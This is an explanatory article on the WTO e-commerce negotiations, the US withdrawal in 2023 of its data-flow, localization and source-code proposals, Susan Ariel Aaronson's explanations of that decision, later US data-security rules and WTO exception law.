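# Susan Ariel Aaronson on the WTO e-commerce talks and the US retreat on data flows

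## What was being negotiated at the WTO, and what did the United States withdraw?

The Joint Statement Initiative on electronic commerce (JSI) is a set of trade negotiations among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), aimed at writing the first global rules for digital trade. The hardest questions were whether a government may stop data from leaving its territory, require companies to keep data on local servers, or demand the code inside their software. In 2019 the United States proposed rules against all three practices. It withdrew its support in October 2023, and the resulting agreement contains none of those rules.

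Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, called the withdrawal a mistake and has since studied why US policy changed. She directs the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, according to George Washington University's *Susan Ariel Aaronson*. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and co-principal investigator at TRAILS, a US research institute for trustworthy AI.

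The talks go back to a statement that 71 WTO members signed in Buenos Aires on 13 December 2017, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks. The group, which included China, the European Union and the United States, grew to 91 members with more than 90 percent of global trade, as Grieger (2024) reported for the European Parliament's research service.

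Trade lawyers call an agreement among only some WTO members plurilateral. Countries can always sign one as an ordinary treaty among themselves, but making it WTO law requires a consensus of all members to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement. A country that never joined the talks can therefore block that step. In February 2021, India, South Africa and Namibia circulated a paper questioning whether negotiating through joint initiatives is legal at all. Digital Watch notes that defenders of these initiatives see them as a way to revive an organization that struggles to negotiate anything.

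### The proposals of 2019

The first US proposal covered cross-border data flows, the transfer of data from one country to be stored, processed or used in another. Under the version the United States backed in an August 2023 draft, a government could not ban or limit the movement of information across borders, even personal information, when a company covered by the agreement needed the transfer for its business. Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. to end support for WTO e-commerce proposals* (2023) quoted the clause and called it the broadest option under negotiation. A country bound by it could not, for example, prohibit an imported car from contacting its manufacturer's home office for a software update.

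The second proposal concerned data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country's borders. Under the US text, a government could not require a foreign email company to build a data center in the country as a condition of serving customers there. The third proposal would limit when a government may require access to a company's software source code. It would stop a ministry from demanding a foreign firm's code as a condition of sale and passing it to a domestic competitor. Ed Gresser, now at the Progressive Policy Institute, is a former official of the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements. He thinks such demands are often really meant to help competitors.

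The United States also dropped a rule against discriminating between foreign and domestic digital products, such as films or games. Gresser (2023), in *PPI’s Trade Fact of the Week*, counts this as a fourth item, though most accounts leave it out.

The United States had already agreed to rules of the same kind in Chapter 19 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, and in the digital trade agreement it signed with Japan in 2019. Congress approved the North American agreement by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The commercial stake was also large. Gresser puts US exports of digitally delivered services at $720 billion in 2022, about a quarter of all US exports.

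The rules also had limits, because trade agreements include exceptions that let a government depart from a rule for aims such as privacy, public order or national security. In the agreements that served as models, a government may restrict data flows where this is "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", and Gresser gives spam, cybersecurity and disinformation as examples. The source code rule likewise leaves room for regulation and good-faith investigations. But an exception is a defense, so if another country complains, the government that restricted the data normally has to justify itself before a panel. The other country can then argue that the restriction was not "necessary" because a milder measure would have worked.

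### The withdrawal of October 2023

By August 2023 the participants had largely finished the easier provisions. They had not agreed whether to narrow the commitment on data flows, or how far, and the clauses on privacy, localization and source code were also unresolved. The convenors hoped to reach a "substantial conclusion" by the end of the year.

The United States withdrew on Wednesday 25 October, although published accounts give different dates. The statement by USTR (2023) is dated 24 October, and Inside U.S. Trade reported that day that US officials would make the announcement in Geneva on Wednesday morning. Lawder (2023), in the Reuters report *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*, confirmed that they did so on 25 October at a meeting of the JSI. *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), a note by the law firm Wiley, gives the same date. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating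 Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 29 October, which looks like a slip because the same article uses that date for a G7 meeting held three days after the decision.

The statement said that many governments were reviewing their policies on data and source code, and what trade rules meant for those policies. It said the United States had removed its support for proposals that might "prejudice or hinder those domestic policy considerations", to leave enough "policy space" for the debate. Policy space is a government's freedom to regulate at home without breaking its trade commitments. The statement also called the JSI an important initiative and said the United States would remain "an active participant".

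Gresser called the statement "impressively opaque", and USTR did not name any law or bill that the proposals threatened. He asked what the administration wanted to do that the public-policy exception would not already permit, and whether it now considered its agreements with Mexico, Canada, Japan and South Korea inadequate. The withdrawal in Geneva did not change those agreements. The US official in the room gave slightly more detail, according to a transcript seen by Reuters, citing the right to regulate in the public interest and "anticompetitive behavior in the digital economy". In December Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, told the Aspen Security Forum that she had not wanted to get ahead of the debate about regulating technology companies, and that advances in AI had been a wake-up call.

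The United States stayed in the talks and kept supporting a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. On 29 October it joined a G7 statement that opposed "digital protectionism" and criticized "unjustified data localization measures". CSIS found this curious. The statement is compatible with the US retreat on data flows only because it is not binding and each government can judge whether its own measures are "unjustified".

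The decision split Democrats in Congress. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called it "a win for China, plain and simple". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, also on the committee, praised Tai for rejecting an effort by "Big Tech lobbyists" to use trade deals against the administration's competition policy. Republicans were angry about the decision, partly because of how it was made. Inside U.S. Trade reported that the move followed consultations with Congress, but Finance Committee Republicans led by Mike Crapo said USTR had failed to consult Congress and had misled it. CSIS saw no sign that USTR had consulted other agencies with authority over trade policy, except perhaps the Justice Department.

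Business groups almost unanimously opposed the withdrawal. Murphy (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the effect on American companies and their workers would be "swift and painful". The technology industry association CCIA (2023) complained that USTR was reversing core trade rules, one of which the United States had followed for 25 years. Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by large technology companies, argued that the provisions were a direct response to Chinese digital protectionism. Melinda St. Louis, trade director of the consumer group Public Citizen, welcomed the decision. In *U.S. Decision on WTO E-Commerce Talks Today Is a Welcome Step*, she called it a rebuke to Big Tech's attempts to "sabotage regulation" and said it brought trade policy into line with President Biden's AI Bill of Rights.

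### An agreement without data rules

The other participants carried on, and on 26 July 2024 the convenors published the text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Grieger counts 82 members in favor and nine that could not support it, which is probably why the convenors called the text "stabilised" and not final. The United States and Indonesia were among those that did not join. The Institute for International Trade's *The New Agreement on Electronic Commerce updates The World Trade Organisation Rulebook* (2024) gave the early explanation that consultations and elections had so far kept them from signing, which made their absence sound temporary.

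Most of the agreement is about making online transactions work. The full text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), bars governments from rejecting a signature, contract or invoice merely because it is electronic, though their own laws can make exceptions for all three. Customs authorities must put their forms online. Each party must have laws against online fraud, measures against spam and a legal framework for personal data. Article 11 bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties. Much of the rest commits governments only to "endeavour" to support electronic payments, open up government data and cooperate on cybersecurity.

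The agreement has no article on data flows, localization or source code. Article 25 mentions cross-border data transfers, but it is an exception. Under it, nothing in the agreement prevents a party from protecting personal data and privacy, including by measures on cross-border transfers, provided that its law contains "instruments enabling transfers under conditions of general application". The agreement therefore protects the right to restrict transfers of personal data without creating any general duty to allow them. Article 25 also does not require the measure to be "necessary", as the trade lawyer Henry Gao has pointed out. In *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*, Gao also argues that the preamble's language on the right to regulate shifts the burden of proof to the country that complains.

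D. Ravi Kanth, a journalist who covers the WTO for the Third World Network, a group critical of such deals, writes that the Biden administration "substantially diluted" the agreement by removing the provisions on data flows and source code. That goes further than the evidence. The clauses were still in dispute in August 2023, in a group that included both China and the European Union, and the United States could withdraw only its own support. Its withdrawal deprived the broadest version of a powerful backer two months before the convenors' deadline. Nobody can know whether the others would have accepted a narrower version if the United States had kept pushing. Negotiators could still return to these provisions, because Article 35 allows further negotiations on "outstanding issues" from an earlier negotiating document.

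### A treaty outside WTO law

Supporters of the agreement asked the WTO's General Council, which runs the organization between ministerial conferences, to add it to Annex 4 in February and December 2025. Neither request reached consensus. In March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they declared that they would bring the agreement into force among themselves while they kept seeking to make it part of WTO law.

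These interim arrangements amount to a separate treaty that borrows heavily from the WTO. The parties copy the WTO's dispute procedures, but their own committee replaces its Dispute Settlement Body, and appeals go to arbitration. The WTO's Director-General keeps the treaty documents as depositary. The treaty takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The European Union's acceptance counts as 27, so it and 18 others would be enough.

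Early reports give the number of participants as 66 and later ones as 67. Both figures are consistent with the 40 names on the declaration, because the first counts the European Union as its 27 member states and the second also counts the Union itself, which is a WTO member in its own right. The list includes China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India, Brazil or Indonesia.

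By then Donald Trump was president again. His first administration had submitted the 2019 proposals, but the United States still stayed out. Participants told Kanth that it objected to the security exception, procedural measures and the exception for personal data, among other things. These reasons are second-hand and come from unnamed officials. If they are right, the second Trump administration had objections to the text that were separate from the Biden administration's wish for policy space.

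At the same conference, in Yaoundé, ministers deadlocked over the moratorium on customs duties, a temporary promise by all WTO members not to charge duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streamed films (Trade β Blog, *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). The moratorium had been renewed for years, but this time it lapsed. The United States and its co-sponsors said afterwards that an extension to the end of 2030 would have worked for nearly all members, according to the Third World Network. Since 8 May 2026, a group of members has kept the promise among themselves, according to SUFE's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum*, a reposted WTO news item. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce would create a firmer ban among its parties, subject to a review in its fifth year. The United States wanted the moratorium to continue, but it would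 not benefit from this ban because it is not a party to the agreement.

In July 2026 WTO members disputed the treaty's status, which India and Pakistan had put on the General Council's agenda. Pakistan objected to the use of the Director-General and the WTO's staff for a deal the membership had not approved, though it had no problem with the substance. India warned of a precedent that affected the core of the WTO's founding agreement. The United States agreed with them on the central point and told the meeting that the e-commerce deal "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Director-General, replied that acting as depositary complied with international law and that WTO rules did not prevent it, though she urged the participants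 to sort out their position with the other members.

They had not done so by the next General Council meeting, on 5 and 6 October. The United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement from becoming part of WTO law. The European Union disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The meeting ended without decisions, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the duties moratorium as still lapsed.

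The participants are going ahead with ratification regardless. They met on 9 June to prepare for it and aim to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement on 14 October. It closes on 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026).

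## Why does Aaronson think the United States changed its position?

Aaronson has given two explanations. Soon after the withdrawal, she discussed USTR's stated reason, which was to keep room to regulate large technology companies. In later research, she examines growing fear of what China and other rivals could do with Americans' data. That fear explains the restrictions of 2024 and 2025 well, but the October 2023 decision less well, because most of the evidence from that year points to competition policy.

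### Her first account: regulating technology companies

Aaronson (2023) gave her first account in *The U.S.-led digital trade world order is under attack*, published in Fortune on 13 December 2023, seven weeks after the withdrawal. She wrote that Congress and various regulators had been considering new rules for large technology companies, and that USTR wanted policy space to regulate what she called "the tech giants". USTR did not mention the companies in its statement, but the US official in Geneva did speak of anticompetitive behavior, so her reading is fair. She also granted that the administration "meant well".

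Aaronson (2024) discussed the same reason in *Americans Benefit From WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data*, her 26 February 2024 reply to Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel, two critics of digital trade agreements who had defended the withdrawal. She said the phrase "policy space" reminded her of India, which had refused to join the talks because it claimed sovereignty over the data of its people and firms. She did not believe the United States needed to withdraw to keep its freedom to regulate, but she did not suggest that USTR had some other motive.

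Neither article attributes the change to security concerns. Aaronson mentions national security mainly as one of the exceptions that trade agreements already contain. In Fortune she presents TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as a benefit of open data flows because it had kept America's data giants "on their toes". Two days after the second article, President Biden signed an order restricting sales of Americans' data to China.

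### Her second account: the security risks of data

Aaronson gives the security explanation in *A Difficult Balance: Privacy, National Security and the Free Flow of Data*. In the abstract, she says she will examine how and why the United States became more worried about the security risks of free data flows, and what effect the resulting restrictions have had. On her CV, Aaronson (2025) lists "The Evolving US Position on the Free Flow of Data" as current research but has no entry for *A Difficult Balance*, so she probably finished the paper well after the events.

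Aaronson begins the abstract with the October 2023 decision and reports that policy makers doubted whether the WTO proposals still served the national interest. She writes that the United States then "followed through on its concerns" with executive orders on data transfers to China and other adversaries. This wording presents the withdrawal and the orders as parts of a single shift. She does not say in the abstract that USTR withdrew for security reasons, and "national interest" is broad enough to include competition policy.

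Aaronson was already studying the security question before the withdrawal. In *Data Is Dangerous*, Aaronson (2020) asked why "data troves", large stores of personal data held by private firms, had become a national security problem in the United States. She attributes this partly to a series of shocks. Hackers stole personnel records on more than 21 million current and former federal employees and contractors from the Office of Personnel Management, and the US government concluded that China was behind the theft and could combine the records with other data. A group linked to Islamic State published the names, photos and addresses of 100 current and former members of the US military. Obama administration officials also began to fear that China was gaining a technological lead that it could put to military use.

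She then studied five apps and social networks. The clearest case is Strava, which athletes use to record their runs and rides. In November 2017 it published a world map of its users' activity, with the names removed. Two months later a student in Australia noticed that the map made US military bases easy to identify, and other researchers used it to find French and Italian bases in Africa. No one had hacked Strava, which had published the data itself without realizing what it revealed in bulk. The other four cases are Facebook, which failed to protect its users' data, and three apps with actual or alleged foreign connections: FaceApp (Russia), ToTok (the United Arab Emirates) and TikTok.

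Aaronson chose cases in which a US official or agency had asserted a security risk, and she does not claim they are representative. They are therefore better evidence of how officials came to see data as dangerous than of how dangerous it was. She was openly doubtful about the TikTok case and noted that the app also threatened the market share of American competitors.

She mainly criticized US officials for focusing on who owned and used the data while neglecting their own country's failure to govern it. The United States had no national law protecting personal data, so companies could collect and sell it with few limits. Officials responded by banning certain apps and reviewing foreign investments, which she called "nationalistic solutions" to a global risk. Congress kept debating a privacy law without agreeing on one, and by 2020 the country had "achieved no comprehensive solution", according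 to *Data Is Dangerous*.

### The bulk data rule

The most important of the later measures is Executive Order 14117, which Biden signed on 28 February 2024. It required the Justice Department to restrict transfers of sensitive data to "countries of concern". The department's bulk data rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, lists these as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies and people with close ties to those countries, such as a foreign firm at least half owned by a Chinese company.

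The rule covers genetic and related biological data, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, precise location, health records, financial records, and combinations of identifiers such as a Social Security number and a phone's advertising ID. It applies only above a threshold, which is lower for more sensitive data. The threshold is 100 people for genomes, 1,000 devices for location, 10,000 people for health or financial records, and 100,000 people for identifiers. No minimum applies to location data about listed government sites or to data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees.

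The rule bans data brokers from selling such data to the six countries. It also bans deals that would give those countries bulk genetic data or the biological samples from which to derive it. It restricts three other kinds of deal that give access to the data. An American company may hire an employee in China, buy services from a Chinese vendor or accept a Chinese investment if it meets the government's security requirements. If it sells the data to a buyer in some other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the six.

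The rule covers data even after people's names are removed, which makes sense after the Strava case. But a broker can still collect the same location records and sell them to another American company. The rule closely fits Aaronson's description of 2020 because it controls who receives the data and leaves the domestic market mostly alone.

Swire and Sacks (2026), in *Personal Data as a Dual-Use Technology*, see the rule as part of a larger change. They argue that US law has begun to treat personal data as a technology with both civilian and military uses, as it has long treated some chips and chemicals. They say the US has used this rationale "particularly since early 2024", which was after the withdrawal in Geneva.

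### Did security concerns cause the withdrawal?

There is some evidence that national security concerns contributed to the change. In May 2022, before the United States withdrew its support at the WTO, Reuters reported that the administration was drafting an order to keep Americans' data from foreign adversaries. According to an analysis of the finished order in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the United States had withdrawn its support "in part for national security reasons". But the analysis appeared after the order, when it was easy to see the two decisions as one policy.

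The evidence for competition policy as a reason is more direct. *US Digital Trade Policy Is in Limbo and That's Not Good*, a post from AEI, a free-market think tank that opposed the withdrawal, describes anti-Big Tech populists as one of the main camps in the debate. AEI links the decision to Tai's support for Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who wanted to rein in or break up the largest technology companies. In a 2023 speech at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, Tai had made attacking entrenched private power a key mission for USTR.

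Tai was still talking about market power the next summer. Barfield (2024), in *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, quotes her complaint that AI systems rely on masses of data accumulated by "very, very large, dominant players in our economy". Barfield thought AI was just her latest excuse for blocking digital trade rules. Even if he was right, the reason she gave concerned American companies, although by then she could have cited a presidential order on China.

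Fear of data reaching China is a poor reason for USTR to have dropped the source code rule. A much better reason is that regulators may want to inspect algorithms for bias or unfair competition.

According to CCIA's *Correcting the Record* (2024), USTR abandoned its proposals on data transfers in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework talks in the summer of 2023, before it did so at the WTO. The United States led the Indo-Pacific talks, which included 13 other countries but not China or any of the other five countries in the bulk data rule. If fear of China had been the main motive, the United States should have had less reason to drop its proposals there than at the WTO, where China took part. This makes a security motive look less likely but does not rule it out, because data can travel on from a friendly country to a hostile one.

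The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, also seems to have had doubts about the decision. CSIS saw signs of a disagreement with USTR in a council press briefing. A letter to USTR from the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, cites a Politico report from November 2023 that the council and USTR were "at odds". In Fortune, Aaronson reported that the council was meeting with stakeholders that December "to rethink this decision". These reports suggest that the council did not ask for the withdrawal. But the council also deals with allies and international economics, so other security officials may have felt differently.

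One such group could have been in the Justice Department, the only agency that CSIS thought USTR might have consulted. This does not settle much, because the department includes both the antitrust lawyers who were suing Google and the National Security Division, which later wrote the bulk data rule.

Another explanation is the Biden administration's wider economic doctrine. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued in April 2023 that trade policy had relied too much on opening markets, and that the government should closely guard a small set of sensitive technologies. A government that accepted both ideas could, without a single plan, oppose the WTO proposals for the sake of domestic regulation and support the bulk data rule for the sake of security. But the doctrine is too general to explain why USTR acted when it did, and Sullivan's own staff reportedly disagreed with USTR.

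The evidence for an electoral motive is thin. The decision came a year before a presidential election and pleased Elizabeth Warren and other critics of large technology companies, but a disputed clause in a WTO draft seems unlikely to win many votes. The decision also angered many in Congress. On 30 November 2023, 32 senators from both parties, including Wyden and Crapo, wrote to Biden asking him to reverse it.

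Records from USTR and the Justice Department could show which of these explanations is right. If the officials drafting the data order warned USTR in 2023 that the WTO text would hinder them, Aaronson's second account would explain the withdrawal itself. If the files are mostly about antitrust bills and access to algorithms, her first account was right. It would also help to know whether USTR asked for a broader security exception before it abandoned the rules. That would have been the obvious solution to a security problem, since the US agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan combine free data flows with security exceptions, as the Atlantic Council has noted. Executive Order 14117 states that it imposes no general requirement to store data in the United States.

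For now, the most likely explanation is that competition and regulatory concerns led the United States to withdraw, and security concerns made the withdrawal harder to reverse. The administration was still reconsidering its position on data flows when Biden signed the order, and analysts told Inside U.S. Trade the following week that the order "further complicates" matters. Having signed it, the administration would have found it awkward to return to Geneva and defend the free flow of data.

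### Policy since 2025

The second Trump administration kept the bulk data rule, which took effect 11 weeks into its term. It also inherited two laws that Congress passed in 2024. One bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and the other required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban. The administration approved a deal for the sale in January 2026, according to an overview in Lawfare, which describes the United States as building "a digital fortress of its own". Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, wants the government to go further and use existing law to stop American firms from selling AI training data to Chinese laboratories.

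The administration takes a very different view of other countries' restrictions. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign rules that burden American technology companies, including limits on cross-border data flows. That July, Indonesia agreed to recognize the United States as having adequate data protection, so that personal data could move to the US. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton complains that US trade policy treats every Canadian attempt to help govern AI infrastructure as a trade barrier, while the administration counts on Canada's land and electricity for that infrastructure.

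Critics of the technology industry called this inconsistent from the start. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Must Choose Between Big Tech and U.S. Sovereignty* points out that the United States was attacking foreign limits on data flows while adopting its own, and that 75 percent of countries have some limits or conditions on data transfers. Supporters of open data flows are also unhappy, and Cory and Sinha argued in *Asia Policy* in October 2025 that American firms will lose markets and influence without "a bold and credible U.S.-led strategy" for governing data.

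Aaronson's second account, fear of hostile governments, explains why the United States stops certain data from going to China, but it cannot explain why Washington objects when Canada wants more control over its own data. The administration's view of security is wider than the one she described in 2020. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) finds that the United States now regards technological dominance, including over cloud infrastructure and data flows, as a core security priority. On that view the two positions are consistent, because data should flow freely to American companies but not to their Chinese rivals, an aim that is as much commercial as it is a defense against spying.

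Her older complaint about weak protection at home still applies. In a 2025 article summarized on the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's page *Public Concerns About AI Are Getting Lost in Translation*, she accuses the Trump administration of copying parts of China's data policy by creating a unified federal data set, putting privacy and security at risk. Such a large collection of data could be stolen, as happened at the Office of Personnel Management.

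## Was the withdrawal a mistake, as Aaronson argues?

The withdrawal was partly a mistake. The United States had good reason to refuse the broadest version of the data flow rule, because the usual exceptions protect regulation less reliably than Aaronson suggests. But other trade agreements, including some the United States had signed, already contained stronger exceptions, and USTR did not explain in its statement why it dropped the proposals instead of asking for those.

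### Aaronson's case

The administration wanted to settle its domestic policy before it accepted international rules. Aaronson replied that 13 years of research on digital trade had taught her that a country can do both at once. She also wants Congress to regulate the "data giants" and protect personal data, so she agrees with her opponents on much of domestic policy. ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time Out on Digital Trade* (2023) adds that Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union all joined the talks despite their "highly sophisticated regulatory systems". The European example only partly supports her argument, because the EU proposed a data flow rule with a much broader privacy exception than the American one.

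Her main legal argument is that the United States already had the policy space it wanted. She writes that every trade agreement contains exceptions that let a government breach the rules to protect users from harm, preserve social stability or protect national security. She and her critics disagree mainly about whether governments can do this in practice.

She also argues that the rules benefit users as well as large companies, because users gain from certainty about where data can go. As evidence that the world needs clearer rules, she cites an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that shows barriers to computer services gradually rising. The index does not show how much users lose from those barriers, or whether a WTO rule would have removed them.

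The decision was also inconsistent with other US statements. In the Declaration on the Future of the Internet, which the United States led in 2022, the signatories promised to promote "data free flows with trust", and the White House used similar language in that year's National Security Strategy. On 14 November 2023, three weeks after the withdrawal, the United States and Japan promised to keep working together on cross-border data flows. Aaronson is right that the policy changed direction, and an article in Lawfare likewise describes a break with a position that went back to the Clinton administration. But the US statements were political, so the United States did not break a legal commitment, and "with trust" leaves plenty of room for regulation.

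Aaronson offers less evidence on credibility. In Fortune, she reported that allies were confused and worried about American reliability, but she named none. Senator Wyden accused USTR of "abandoning our democratic allies", according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks*. The Lawfare article suggests that at least one ally had less reason to complain, because US policy seemed to be moving toward the European view that governments should restrict the autonomy of large technology companies.

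Aaronson's comparison with India is the weakest part of her case. India claims sovereignty over data, and she objects that users in many countries can use the same data, so its value does not belong to one nation. That is a good answer to India, but USTR had made no such claim. Unlike India, USTR stayed in the talks and asked only for time to decide how to regulate companies.

### The case for withdrawing

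Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel run Rethink Trade, a program at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. In the Tech Policy Press article that prompted Aaronson's reply, they argued that some of the proposals would set "binding and enforceable constraints on domestic tech policy", including policy on privacy, competition, AI oversight and gig work. They have since made the argument at greater length with Jai Vipra, an AI policy researcher, in *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026). It compares the data rules in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, the model for the US proposals, with those in two other agreements.

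They first point to how much the American rule covers. The WTO's Appellate Body has read the word "restriction" to include anything with a limiting effect, so a privacy law that merely sets conditions on transfers would breach the rule unless an exception applied. A tax on the sale of personal data, such as the 3.3 percent tax a Washington State legislator proposed in 2017, might breach it too. The rule also protects transfers to any country, including those that never signed the agreement. The EU's agreement with New Zealand covers only data moving between the two parties and bans a short list of specific practices.

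They also argue that trade rules are hard to undo. Congress can amend a law by majority vote, but changing a trade agreement requires the consent of every party. Katherine Tai called it "policy suicide" to set strict international rules before the country had decided its own policy. The economist Joseph Stiglitz agreed with her. In *Big Tech How It Blocks Democratic Processes to Serve Itself* (2024), he accused technology companies of using trade agreements to constrain the domestic debate without the public noticing.

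Later events support them. Since 2023 the United States has adopted the bulk data rule and the 2024 law on data brokers, and Montana has banned the storage of genetic and biometric data in countries under US sanctions. All of these conflict with the data flow rule the United States proposed in 2019, unless an exception applies. Few people in 2019 would have predicted that Washington would want such laws, which is a good reason to be careful about permanent promises.

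However, the United States adopted these measures while the agreement with Mexico and Canada was in force, and Rangel and colleagues cite no challenge to any of them. The risk they describe is real but has not yet harmed the United States.

Some of their examples are also weak. They say that a requirement to store US government data on American servers might violate the rule. But the digital trade chapter of the North American agreement excludes government procurement, an exclusion that Canada may use for its own government cloud, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. They also suggest that a foreign company could challenge an order from the Federal Trade Commission to delete an AI model trained on improperly obtained data. That case would be hard to win, because the order concerns how the company got the data, not sending it abroad. The company would also need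 to persuade its government to bring the case. At a panel described by AEI, Wallach went further and said the rules did not allow limits on data flows "under any circumstances", which ignores the exception in the text.

### What a government must prove

Article XIV of the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) sets out the general exceptions. Once a panel finds that a law breaks a rule, the government defending the law has to pass three tests to rely on an exception.

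1. The law must serve an aim on the list. The list includes public morals, public order, health, and compliance with other lawful rules, such as those on fraud and the privacy of personal data.
2. The law must be "necessary" for that aim. The panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the law contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The complaining country can propose a milder alternative, and the defending government must then show that the alternative is not reasonably available or would not protect the public as well.
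3. The government must apply the law fairly. The opening paragraph of the article, which lawyers call the chapeau, rules out arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions on trade. Bartels (2015) explains that the chapeau applies in addition to the conditions attached to each aim.

A dispute over internet gambling shows that a government can pass the first two tests and still lose. Jay Cohen, an American, moved to Antigua and set up an online and telephone betting business. A US appeals court ruled against him in July 2001, and his case became the basis of Antigua's complaint at the WTO, according to *Taking a Gamble on Public Morals*. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the American ban on remote gambling was necessary to protect public morals. But another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the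 United States failed the third test because it could not show that it treated foreign companies equally. It kept its gambling laws anyway, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year.

Each side can use this case. A trade lawyer would say the chapeau should catch a ban that exempts domestic companies. But legislatures often have to exempt a powerful industry to pass a law. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) criticizes the dominant approaches to exceptions because they protect a government only to the extent that it pursues a single permitted aim, which is not how domestic politics works. A US privacy law full of compromises could have the same problem.

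The data flow exception in the North American agreement is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it covers any "legitimate public policy objective" rather than a fixed list of aims. But it keeps the other two tests and also requires that the restriction be no greater than necessary. The agreement's ban on data localization has no such exception, as Rangel and colleagues note, so a government has to rely on the general exceptions.

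### How often the defense works

The figure critics quote most often is that governments succeeded in two of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions. It comes from *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel 2022), written for the consumer group Public Citizen and edited by Wallach. Rangel counted every use of the exceptions for goods and services since the WTO began in 1995. WTO tribunals considered the defense in 40 of the 48 cases and rejected it on the aim in nine, on necessity or a similar test in 17, and on the chapeau in 12. Both successes were American conservation measures, one to protect sea turtles and the other to protect dolphins. No government had won with the services exceptions.

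Public Citizen's totals have varied a little. An earlier paper, *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the WTO's “General Exception”*, found one success, while *With Major Reforms Needed to WTO Rules and Procedures* lists 48 losses and two wins. Rangel leaves out a French ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban met the conditions for an exception, but it found no violation to excuse, so he does not count the case. Including it would make three successes in 49. The 2026 paper repeats the 2022 count.

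None of this makes much difference. The more serious problem is that these cases are not a random sample of regulations. Governments usually challenge laws they expect to defeat, and they never challenge most privacy or safety laws. By Rangel's count, defending governments lose about 91 percent of WTO cases that reach a final ruling. He takes this as a sign of bias, but it could equally mean that complainants choose their cases well, in which case a 96 percent failure rate for the exceptions is not so surprising.

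His figures also show that governments pass the necessity test 39 percent of the time, so it is difficult but not hopeless. A government that loses can sometimes fix its law. The United States lost the sea turtle case in 1998 because of how it applied its ban on shrimp imports. It then changed its practice and won in 2001.

The count shows that a government should not promise free data flows expecting the exceptions to protect its most important laws. It does not show that a privacy law has a 96 percent chance of being struck down, and a WTO panel cannot strike down a law in any case. According to CEPR's *Implications of the US Withdrawal of Support*, when a campaigner cited the figure to a European Commission official who had defended the exceptions, the official conceded that the record was "not 100 percent".

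The European Union had already decided not to rely on the general exceptions. A 2016 study by researchers at the University of Amsterdam concluded that they would not protect Europe's data protection law from broad promises on data flows. After a long argument between its trade and privacy officials, the European Commission adopted a different model in 2018. The EU's agreement with New Zealand follows that model and lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data and privacy, which leaves a panel very little to review.

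The European clause undermines Aaronson's claim that the existing exceptions were enough. But it also weakens the case for withdrawing, because it shows that a government can accept rules on data flows and keep control of its privacy law. The Baker Institute's *Biden Should Reengage International Digital Trade Rules* takes a middle position, supporting rules against protectionism that leave genuine privacy regulation alone. Tai's supporters could reply that the European clause covers only privacy, while the United States was also worried about competition and AI.

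### The security exception

The WTO's security exception, by contrast, has no chapeau and lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must still fall into one of a few categories, mainly nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or another "emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about how much of this a panel may review, as Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* explains. The United States has long insisted that each country judges for itself.

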